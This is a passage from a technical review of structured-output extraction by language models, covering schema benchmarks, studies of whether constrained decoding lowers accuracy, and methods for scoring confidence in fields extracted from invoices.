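Broken JSON was rare on text. It affected less than 2% of replies for 19 of the 21 models, though the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 13.2%. The median model's replies fit the schema 97.5% of the time, and those that fit rarely lacked a field. Models lost most of their points on values that were present and had the right type but did not match the correct answer.

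Some of those mismatches were plainly wrong. In a meeting about a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", one model returned "25 to 35". Another turned a "country music artist" into an "American country music artist", although the source gave no nationality. A third replaced "around 30 minutes" with "A bit more than real time". Other mismatches were harmless, such as "First of December" for "December 1st", or a book's ISBN without the letters "ISBN" in front. The paper gives examples of both kinds but no count of either, so readers can't tell from it how many mismatches would have caused a wrong payment.

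Measured accuracy can be much higher when people judge the extracted values. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026), four reviewers assessed what two models had extracted from 30 car recall notices, and 98.6% of their 720 field ratings were "fully correct". Recall notices may also be easier to extract values from than meetings or old scans.

Long sources remain difficult even under more forgiving scoring rules. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Its scoring ignored the order of records and converted dates to one format before comparing them. Gemini 3.5 Flash still fell from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on those of more than 50. General-purpose models often stopped before the end of a long list. The team's own commercial product, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, scored 94.4% on the long documents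 and ranked first.

Small error rates per field add up over a document. The specially trained model in *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026) extracted 99.65% of the values in heart-scan reports correctly, but got every value right in only 89.55% of the reports.

### Newer models

JigsawStack has kept adding to the benchmark since the paper. Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* now covers 29 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest value accuracy, at 82.0% overall and 84.5% on text. The best image and audio scores have not changed. GPT-5.5 scored 79.5%, slightly below GPT-5.4's 79.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by less than one percentage point.

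Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* takes these small differences as a sign that more computing power has not solved the problem. But the scoring may be part of the reason the differences are small. If many of the remaining mismatches come from wording, list order or errors in the answer key, a model that reads better can't score much higher.

In late November 2026 the company's results still included no GPT-6, Claude 5.5 or Gemini 4 model. All three families were in use by then, and SvelteBench, a coding benchmark, lists GPT-6.2, Gemini 4, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1. Fronset's *Schema Filling and Fact Extraction Need Different Models and Checks* has scores for some of the new models on a different scale. At turning text into structured output, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9.78, against a median of 9.24. At listing the separate facts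 in a text, the best model, GPT-6 Luna, scored only 7.69. Fronset suggests that a schema gives the model fixed slots to fill, while listing facts requires it to decide what counts as a fact and when the list is complete.

### Turning enforcement on

Singh and colleagues also repeated the audio test on three models with the provider enforcing the schema. The table's last column is again value accuracy divided by the rate of valid JSON.

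| Model | Valid JSON | Value accuracy | Accuracy within valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.860 → 0.956 | 0.237 → 0.270 | 0.276 → 0.282 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.773 → 0.869 | 0.190 → 0.212 | 0.246 → 0.244 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.869 → 0.808 | 0.180 → 0.173 | 0.207 → 0.214 |

Value accuracy changed by between -0.007 and +0.033, and nearly all of that change tracked the share of replies that were valid JSON. Among valid replies, accuracy hardly changed. Enforcement turned some of the Gemini models' invalid replies into valid ones, which were about as accurate as the rest.

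GPT-5.4's drop is odd, and the paper does not explain it. Some replies may have been cut off at the 2,048-token limit, or OpenAI's service may have rejected some of the schemas. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* reports that, under enforcement, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes reasoned in a loop until it ran out of tokens and never produced valid JSON. GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning turned off, so this is unlikely to explain its drop.

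The drop amounts to about seven of 115 records. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five between two independent samples of that size. But both runs used the same transcripts, so the right test depends on how many records changed in each direction, which the paper does not report. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if seven replies became invalid and none became valid, but a plausible one if twelve became invalid and five became valid. The comparison is not good evidence that enforcement generally makes GPT-5.4's formatting worse, and it covers neither text nor images.

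The software between the model and the business application also affects how often answers are valid. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran five business tasks, including invoice extraction and database queries, through six Python setups with the same model. All six requested structured output. The three built on the libraries PydanticAI, LangGraph and DSPy returned valid answers almost every time, but the other three did so much less often, and only 68% of all 5,400 runs returned a valid answer. Many of the valid answers still failed automatic checks of their content, especially in extraction and in questions about company policy.

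### Which failures enforcement repairs

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (September 2026), Chavan tested five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. Each model did every task without constraints, then with Outlines and then with XGrammar. To distinguish types of failure, Chavan scored validity and correct content separately, calling them structural and semantic correctness.

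Without constraints, the two Llama models each returned an invalid answer on three of the 14 tasks, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini on one each, and Qwen3-4B on none. With either engine, every answer was valid, and in some cases the constraints also corrected the content. When extracting prices from a receipt without constraints, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote them as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. The prices were correct, so once the engine blocked the quotation mark, both models wrote the right numbers and their score on the task rose from 0 to 1.

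Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without constraints, and scored 0.2 each time. The schema required at least one call, so a single call was valid. A stricter schema could have required two calls, but it could not have ensured that the email made sense. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks with an email body that read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", because the scoring checked only that the email had a body.

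With XGrammar, average content accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.986 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.777 to 0.991 for the 3-billion one. The smaller model with XGrammar did far better than the larger one without it. Chavan also concludes that the remaining failures depend on model size, but the evidence for that is weak. Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest score under XGrammar, 0.943, and the missing email call accounts for the entire shortfall.

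## Does forcing a format make models less accurate?

Enforcing a schema raised the content scores of the small models that Chavan tested, and Geng and colleagues found no loss on reasoning problems. Other researchers have measured large drops, in one case from 92.5% to 35.0%. The results conflict partly because a company that wants JSON usually makes two changes at once, asking for the format in the prompt and having an engine enforce it. The format may also leave the model less room to work out an answer before giving it.

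### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason worse when they answer in JSON. The tasks included joining the last letters of four names and solving math word problems. The models answered in free text, in JSON requested by the prompt, and in JSON mode, which enforces JSON's syntax. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Last letters: free text / JSON on request / JSON mode | Math: free text / JSON on request / JSON mode |
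|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57 / 25 / 2 | 77 / 49 / 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65 / 77 / 1 | 89 / 89 / 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70 / 28 / 8 | 75 / 49 / 65 |

Bad formatting does not explain most of these losses. A second model picked the answer out of each reply, so a correct answer in broken JSON could still count, and the team averaged results over several wordings of each prompt. The team traced GPT-3.5's loss on the last-letter task to its JSON-mode replies, which all put the answer before the reason. A model writes from left to right, so a reason that follows the answer cannot help to produce it. On classification tasks, a format often helped. When choosing among 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 42% of the time in free text and 85% in JSON mode.

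Writing for dottxt, the company behind the Outlines library, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were not equivalent. The JSON-mode prompt he examined told Llama to "use the tool" but never mentioned JSON or named the fields. Kurt reran three tasks on the same model with a prompt that showed the schema and a worked example. When the schema was enforced, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on the math problems, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on tracking swapped objects.

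Kurt's objection undermines Llama's JSON-mode results, but not the results for JSON on request. In that condition the prompt described the fields, and two of the three models in the table still did much worse. Kurt's rerun also did more than add the missing schema. It restricted the answer field to four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers, and its four-point gain on 150 questions amounts to six questions. When Tam and colleagues tried OpenAI's newer schema enforcement on GPT-4o mini, most of the gap disappeared. Compared with free text, the model lost about three points on math and one on swapped objects, and gained three on last letters. Each difference was smaller than the spread between prompt wordings in free text.

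### Separating the request from the enforcement

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately, by running the same prompts with and without enforcement. The study tested six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on math, science and logic problems in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most formatted replies were shorter than the free ones, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. This suggests that asking for a format makes models write out less of their reasoning, or reason differently.

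Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. With enforced JSON, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better than in free text. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON well, but its math accuracy fell by 59 points when OpenAI's service enforced XML, an older notation that marks fields with tags. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained it for structured output only in JSON.

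The scoring gives credit for correct answers in the wrong format, which a person could read but a payment program could not use. Enforcing JSON raised the share of valid replies from 65.0% to 96.2% and lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 54.3%. If correct answers are equally common among valid and invalid replies, enforcement raised the share of replies that were both valid and correct, and therefore usable by software, from about 37% to 52%.

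*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, attributes more of the loss to enforcing the format than to asking for it. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between -5.7 and +3.4 points across three models, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on GPT-OSS-20B (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. An average across models can therefore hide a large loss in one of them.

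### Valid answers that are wrong

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In the main test, three models (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) each attempted 1,000 short problems, first with a prompt requesting JSON and then with an enforced schema that had only an answer field.

| | JSON on request | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100% |
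| Correct, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and usable by software | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the schema barely changed the number of answers that software could use, but it turned failures that a program would have caught into wrong answers that fit the schema. On two-step arithmetic, nearly all the correct answers without enforcement came in replies that broke the schema, possibly because those replies included intermediate steps that the schema had no field for. With enforcement, the two Qwen models lost accuracy, while SmolLM2 gained.

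Ray's second test is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, and every entry was valid with or without format enforcement. But the number of correct entries fell from 183 without enforcement to 96 with it. In 102 of the 104 incorrect entries, the only error was the meeting's length. For example, one 30-minute meeting was entered as 180 minutes.

Blocking invalid tokens should not cause these errors. If a model always picks its most probable token and its unconstrained answer is already valid, every token in that answer was permitted, so blocking the others changes nothing. Random sampling would make two runs differ, but it is unlikely to account for a difference of 102 errors in a single field. The engine may instead have enforced rules that are not in the schema. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) notes that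 JSON Schema does not specify where whitespace may go, so enforcement libraries make different choices, and that most models are sensitive to spacing. If an engine forbids the space a model usually puts before a number, the model might produce a different number.

### Large drops in two other tests

*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) mainly tests TOON, a compact notation meant to save tokens, but it also compares plain JSON with JSON whose syntax is enforced. Each of 21 models produced four records, including an order and an invoice, in all three formats. Hermes 4 405B's first-try accuracy fell from 92.5% in plain JSON to 35.0% with enforced syntax. After up to three rounds of correction, it reached 100% with enforced syntax, compared with 92.5% in plain JSON. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's first-try accuracy rose from 0% in plain JSON to 75% with enforced syntax. TOON did worse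 than either kind of JSON, and no model got the invoice right in TOON on the first try.

Matveev concludes that enforcement helps weak models and often hinders strong ones. The evidence for this is limited, since results hardly changed for most of the models, including strong ones such as Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model also had to produce only four records. Matveev repeated each record ten times, but at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. The drop for Hermes amounts to about two more failed records out of four.

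In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same kind of math problems as Tam and colleagues. They counted an answer only if it was both correct and valid. Compared with a simple prompt that asked for JSON, enforcing the format lowered the score from 44.4% to 19.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 74.3% to 46.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. It raised the score from 0% to 22.9% for Gemma 2 9B. But the prompt used with enforcement left out the formatting instructions, so this comparison has the same weakness that Kurt found in the 2024 study. Enforced replies also took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as replies to a prompt with no formatting at all, which is far more overhead than the newer engines add.

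Gemma solved 88.4% of the problems but scored 0% because it wrapped every reply in a code fence, the marks that set off program code in a chat window. GPT-4o did the same and also scored 0%, with 95.7% of its answers correct. The team works at Alomana and promotes its own tool for rewriting prompts. The tool helped Gemma mainly by adding an instruction to leave out the fence, which a line of ordinary code could also have removed.

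### A proof that enforcement does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, a paper from October, prove that enforcement cannot lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. Take a fixed prompt and a fixed piece of reasoning, and let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, written as a sequence of $T$ tokens. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$, given that the model has written $Y^*$ correctly so far. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by $Z_t$, so the probability of the whole correct answer becomes

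$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. If the model would open with a code fence half the time and otherwise never break the format, then $Z_1 = 0.5$, and enforcement doubles the chance of the correct answer.

The mathematics is sound, but the theorem's first premise is that the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same. A company that moves from free text to JSON changes all three. The theorem therefore does not cover the difference found in the team's own tests, where Llama 3 8B solved 2.0% of the last-letter problems when it reasoned inside enforced JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and gave only the answer in JSON.

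The second premise is that the constraint permits the correct answer, and that a correct answer in any other form counts as wrong. Suppose a model writes the right answer inside a code fence 80% of the time, the right answer without a fence 5% of the time, and a wrong answer without a fence 15% of the time. Enforcing the format blocks the fenced answers, and the remaining probabilities rescale to 25% right and 75% wrong. Accuracy rises from 5% to 25% under strict scoring, but falls from 85% to 25% for a program that strips fences before reading the reply. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that anyone who accepts fenced JSON must also allow it in the schema.

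In their tests, Gemma 2 9B's score on math problems in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% with enforcement, but only 0.2% of its replies without enforcement had counted as readable. Most of that gain probably came from the scoring, given the 88.4% that Galeone and colleagues found inside Gemma's code fences.

In Ray's calendar test, all the free entries were valid and 91.5% were correct, but 48.0% of the enforced entries were correct. If the theorem's premises had held, the enforced entries should have done at least as well as the free ones, apart from chance, so at least one premise must have failed here too.

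The experiments agreed with the proof where the conditions held. Enforcing only the format never lowered a model's average on the last-letter tasks, and made no difference to models that already followed it. Adding a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters helped more, by up to 17.4 points. In one case, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the rule restored the missing "a". Such a rule is safe only if every correct answer satisfies it.

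### Masking tokens and choosing among whole answers

Enforcement can also pick a different valid answer from the one the model favors overall, because the mask checks only whether an answer can still end validly, not how likely it is to. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and each start leads to just one valid answer. Without enforcement, only a tenth of the answers that start with A end validly, while all those that start with B do. The model therefore gives B's valid answer 10% of the time and A's 9% of the time, but with enforcement it gives A's 90% of the time.

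| Method | Answer A | Answer B | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free attempt | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Masking | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Free attempts until one is valid | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |

The last row gives the model's distribution over valid answers, for example $0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) \approx 0.47$ for A. Masking gives A 90% of the time because it permits both starts, and the model can't go back once it reaches A's unlikely continuation. A blocked comma could turn "89,000" into 890000 in the same way.

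The theorem holds here, but it compares masking only with a single free attempt. If B is correct, masking and a single free attempt each give the right answer 10% of the time, so masking does no harm in the theorem's sense. Repeating free attempts until one is valid would give the right answer 53% of the time, taking about five attempts on average. If A is correct, masking does best, at 90%. The distortion can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the model's more probable start leads to the right answer.

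Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give a starker example. A format allows 00000 or any five binary digits that begin with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. A model that picks each digit at random should produce 00000 once in 17 times, but with masking it does so half the time. Exact corrections can take a lot of computation. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), one well-known method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small add-on that estimates, for each permitted token, how likely the answer is to end up valid. By a standard measure of divergence, the add-on brought the output four to five times closer to the model's own distribution than masking did, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. They did not measure whether the answers were right.

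Another approach is to train the model for the format it must follow. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks with enforced formats, with no added overhead when the model is in use.

### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer field. For the invoice, the model would first note which figure is the total and which is the tax, and then fill in the amount. *CRANE* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this to help. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so if the format allows only a short answer, the model can't solve some problems, however well the engine works. In a smaller study by Ray, with four models, adding a reasoning field to the answer field raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%. The company pays for the extra tokens, and the engine has to compute masks for the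 reasoning too. A reasoning field isn't always enough, since Llama 3 8B had one when it scored 2.0% on last letters.

The model can also reason in free text, with the engine enforcing the format only for the answer. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Thinking Before Constraining* (January 2026), in which a particular token switches enforcement on. In their October tests, it added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. The developer needs control over how the model generates text, which hosted services don't usually give. However, a model with built-in reasoning works in much the same way if the service leaves the reasoning unconstrained. Lee and colleagues found that turning on reasoning significantly improved formatted answers in 43 of 72 comparisons and made them worse in 11.

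The model can do the two jobs in separate calls, answering in free text in the first and converting that answer to JSON in the second. This significantly improved results in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay. The second call can also introduce copying errors, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama. If the free-text answer is already valid JSON, ordinary code can repackage it without another call. Ray did this with the calendar entries and kept the full 91.5%.

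### What separates the studies

Most of the large accuracy losses appeared where enforcing a format came with a worse prompt or a schema that left no room for reasoning. When Kurt, Lee and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt the same, the average effect of enforcement ranged from a small loss to a gain. Whether the effect is a loss or a gain often depends on how correct answers in the wrong format are scored. Lee and colleagues give them credit and find a small loss, while Nguyen and colleagues count them as wrong and find gains.

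A few results don't fit this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25 points from enforcement alone, Hermes 4 405B failed on records it could produce without enforcement, and GPT-5.4 nano broke down in XML but not in JSON. These failures seem specific to certain combinations of model, engine and format, so a theorem or an average over other models can't rule them out for a new model.

The effect also depends on the task. Nearly all the losses come from math, logic and letter puzzles, where a model needs to work through several steps. Copying a supplier's name from an invoice takes much less reasoning, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction. When Singh and colleagues turned enforcement on for meeting transcripts, value accuracy changed by at most 0.033. But accuracy fell by almost half on Ray's calendar task, which was also simple extraction. *Inference for Reasoning Models*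 therefore advises developers to compare accuracy with and without enforcement on the exact model they plan to use. For a payment program, that comparison should separately count answers that fit the format but are wrong.

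## Confidence scores for fields extracted from business documents

A model can read the supplier on an invoice correctly but misread the amount, so a payment program needs a confidence figure for each field. A clerk could then check one doubtful amount instead of the whole invoice. Developers can get this figure from token probabilities or the model's stated confidence. They can also repeat the extraction and count how often the results agree, or train a separate program to predict errors from other evidence.

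### Combining token probabilities

Suppose the model writes the amount 1480.00 as three tokens, "148", "0" and ".00", with probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99. The probability of the whole value is the product:

$$0.98 \times 0.90 \times 0.99 = 0.873.$$

The product shrinks as values get longer, even if the model is just as sure of each token. A six-token value in which each of those probabilities occurs twice has a product of $0.873^2 = 0.762$. To remove the effect of length, developers usually take the geometric mean. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, write it as the exponential of the average log-probability. For a value with $n$ tokens,

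$$s = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right) = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

This gives 0.956 for both the three-token and the six-token value.

The geometric mean of a field's token probabilities can be high even when one digit is uncertain, especially in a long field. If one token has a probability of 0.50 and the others 0.99, the mean is 0.79 for a three-token amount and 0.94 for a 12-token invoice number, although one wrong digit makes the whole invoice number wrong. A developer can guard against this by also recording the lowest token probability.

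The score measures how likely the model was to write that text, given the prompt and the document. It takes almost no extra computation because the model computes the probabilities anyway, but some services don't reveal them. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives Anthropic's models and certain reasoning models from OpenAI and Google as examples. The score can be too low when a right answer has several forms, since the model may divide its probability between "Norden Paper" and "Norden Paper Ltd." It can be too high when the error happened before the model wrote anything. If a smudge makes 1480 look like 7480, the model may give 7480 a high probability.

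### Asking a model how sure it is

Stated confidence works with any service and needs only a few extra tokens, for example in a confidence field next to each value. In early research on whether models can judge their own answers, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that large models could estimate fairly well whether they were right, but less reliably on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before it was trained on people's preferences between answers, and less so afterward. The same year, Xiong and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a figure, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, and found them generally overconfident. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) suggests this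 happens because a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do.

In newer results, calibration differs by model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98% but its accuracy was about 82%, while Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Stated confidence scores also tend to be coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the scores from models without built-in reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. As a result, many fields share the same score, and a threshold can't separate them.

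A model's confidence usually stays high when its answer rests on a misunderstanding. Abbasli and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions built around common misconceptions and found that a score based on the model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.412. An invoice model that extracts the pre-tax total as the amount due could likewise report high confidence in the wrong value.

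Goh and Mueller, of the software company Cleanlab, instead have a model check the finished answer. They found that a single call checked each field less well when it had to score all of them, and tended to overlook errors in some fields when it scored only the whole document. Their system, CONSTRUCT, therefore makes five checking calls in parallel. Some score the whole document, some score each field, and some list suspicious fields before scoring the document. The system gives listed fields a score of 0.1 and all others 0.9, then averages these with the direct field scores.

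CONSTRUCT also turns field scores into a document score with the harmonic mean, which stays low if any field is doubtful. Take four fields with scores of 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. Their ordinary mean is 0.54, but their harmonic mean is

$$\frac{4}{\frac{1}{0.99} + \frac{1}{0.03} + \frac{1}{0.16} + \frac{1}{0.98}} \approx 0.10.$$

Goh and Mueller report that CONSTRUCT finds errors better than existing techniques across four datasets and several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They designed it to rank answers, not to give calibrated probabilities. The checking model also receives only the input given to the extracting model, so if the scanned text is wrong, it has no better source to check the answer against.

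### Repeating the extraction

When a model's extraction of an amount is uncertain, repeated runs may return different amounts. A developer can run the extraction five times, keep the most common answer and use the share of runs that returned it as the confidence, so four matching amounts give 0.8. This costs five times as much as a single extraction. The score measures how stable the answer is, so if the model extracts the total before tax every time, the wrong amount gets a confidence of 1.

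Spotify's *Building Confidence* (2024) describes an early comparison of three confidence scoring methods for a finance team that needed to automate invoices in many languages and layouts. Averaged token probabilities showed no clear relation to accuracy, and a separate judging model gave scores that were hard to interpret and changed between runs. The third method measured agreement through a vote among five different models, and its score rose with accuracy. For production, Spotify gave more accurate models more weight in the vote, then corrected the scores for each field with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed accuracy.

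With few votes, the score can take only a few values. If six of seven models agree, the confidence is 86%, which fails a 90% threshold. Spotify tried giving each of seven models five prompts, and in its example 33 of the 35 answers agreed, for a confidence of 94%. But five answers from one model are not independent, so the finer score may add little information, and it requires 35 calls.

Voting is harder on long text because models word addresses and item descriptions differently. Spotify tried grouping similar answers, but the grouping missed differences such as "0" versus "O", so the team split addresses into street, city and postal code instead. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six kinds of checks and found that voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not fix them.

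### Training a scorer on outside evidence

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence tracked accuracy. In other subject areas, it tracked how concentrated the model's answers were, which is roughly what repeated runs measure. A model trained this way may therefore miss the errors it makes consistently, and a scorer needs evidence from outside the model to catch them.

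*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, June 2026) describes ExtractConf, a confidence scorer for business documents that Kumar developed at the software company Perfios. The main test uses DocILE, a benchmark of 6,680 real invoices with 55 kinds of field. GPT-4o extracted 1,339 fields, and Kumar used 1,072 of them to train the scorer and the other 267 to test it. About 26% of the extracted values were wrong.

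Kumar gives 26% as the failure rate of frontier models, but the test covered only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Filcik (2026), in *Content Understanding adds GPT-6.1, 6, and 5.6*, reports about 96% accuracy for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in Microsoft's own extraction test. That test used different documents and had a language model judge whether values matched, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the newest models probably make fewer errors on invoices, and perhaps different kinds of errors.

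The simple scores did not separate GPT-4o's correct values from its incorrect ones very well. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.705 (chance would give 0.5), stated confidence 0.692 and agreement across five runs 0.744.

ExtractConf reads each document twice, with different instructions. The Hunter call receives a field and has to fill it in, so it tends to invent a value when the field is missing. The Mapper call lists the values it finds in the document, so it tends to miss fields that don't stand out. If Hunter returns a due date and Mapper lists none, the date may be invented. Running Hunter again would not reveal this, because its instructions would still require a value.

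A classifier then combines 40 signals:

- the average, minimum and spread of the token probabilities, and how widely the model divided its probability among alternative tokens
- whether the value appears in the output of text-recognition software (OCR), and how confident that software was in the words
- whether Hunter and Mapper gave the same value
- how far apart on the page the two calls found it, and how sharp the image is there
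- the type of field, such as a date or a number

The classifier, CatBoost, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The table lists the three simple scores first, followed by CatBoost's results with different groups of signals.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
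| Agreement across five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.183 |
| Classifier, token signals only | 0.880 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
| Classifier, OCR signals only | 0.896 | 0.197 | 0.141 |
| Classifier, everything except Mapper | 0.911 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Classifier, all signals | 0.928 | 0.199 | 0.136 |
| All signals, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 | 0.094 |

The largest gain came from using token probabilities better. Averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.705, while a classifier trained on their minimum, spread and other statistics reached 0.880, though it also used the field type and Mapper's token probabilities. Kumar argues that most extraction errors come from the document rather than the model, because OCR signals alone did better than token signals alone. This explanation is plausible, but the test contained only about 71 wrong values, so the 0.016 gap between the two sets of signals could easily be chance.

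Before recalibration, the full classifier had the best ranking but a worse ECE than simple agreement. Kumar corrected this by using a separate set of checked fields to fit an isotonic regression, a step-shaped curve that never decreases. The ECE fell from 0.199 to 0.034, and the ranking hardly changed.

Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy when the system automates the 80% of fields with the highest scores, but this doesn't fit the paper's own data. The test had 267 fields, so about 212 of the top 214 would have to be right. GPT-4o got only about 196 of the 267 right, so even if the scores ranked every correct field first, accuracy would be at most 196/214, or about 92%. The 99.1% figure may apply to a smaller group, since the abstract gives it for "the top confidence band".

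The paper also reports that ExtractConf reduces the area under the risk–coverage curve by 70%, from 0.145 for token probabilities to 0.043. This area is the average error rate among accepted fields as coverage rises from the most confident field alone to all of them. With about 71 errors in 267 fields, a perfect ranking would score about 0.040. ExtractConf's AUROC of 0.928 means that it ranks about 7% of the pairs of correct and incorrect fields in the wrong order. That adds at least 0.014, so the true area can't be below about 0.053. ExtractConf would still be much better than token probabilities, but by less than Kumar reports.

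Kumar also applied the scorer to 828 fields from CORD, a collection of receipts, without retraining it. AUROC fell to 0.858, still well above the simple scores on invoices. Recalibrating the probabilities on labeled receipts lowered the ECE from 0.237 to 0.025. Kumar suggests that about 165 labeled fields are enough for this, but the test used five-fold cross-validation, which normally fits the correction on four fifths of the data, or about 660 fields.

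A company that wants such a scorer has to pay for two model calls and an OCR pass per document, and check perhaps a thousand fields by hand to train it. It can still miss an error when the evidence looks good. For example, if both calls pick the pre-tax total and the print is sharp, nearly every signal supports the wrong amount.

### Linking a value to its place on the page

A clerk can check an amount much faster if the software highlights where it came from. But the highlighted place can be wrong even if the value is right, for instance when 1,480.00 appears both as a line item and as the total. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, October 2026) therefore estimates two probabilities for each field, one that the value is correct and one that the location is correct.

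VERDICT works with any extractor. In the main tests, Gemini 3 Flash extracted the values. A small open model that reads images, Qwen3-VL-4B, then received the page and the values and wrote the coordinates of a box around each one. A neural network estimated the two probabilities from the following evidence:

- the token probabilities of the coordinates
- the small model's internal activity as it wrote them
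- the part of the image inside the box
- a check of whether OCR finds the value there

The small model's internal activity was especially useful on familiar documents. Before the team trained the small model to locate values, adding its internal activity and the image evidence to the token probabilities of the coordinates raised the AUROC for values from 0.730 to 0.914. The team had not stored Gemini's own token probabilities for the values, so the comparison does not show that internal activity works better than the ordinary token-probability score.

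The next table shows the results for values after that training, with all the evidence included. The familiar documents are invoices and other business pages like those used in training. The other two types were new to the system.

| | Familiar documents | Shareholder notices | Foreign-agent registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values correct, all fields | 60% | 77% | 86% |
| AUROC | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |
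| Coverage at a threshold of 0.90 | 45% | 34% | 16% |
| Values correct above the threshold | 94.5% | 81.9% | 97.7% |

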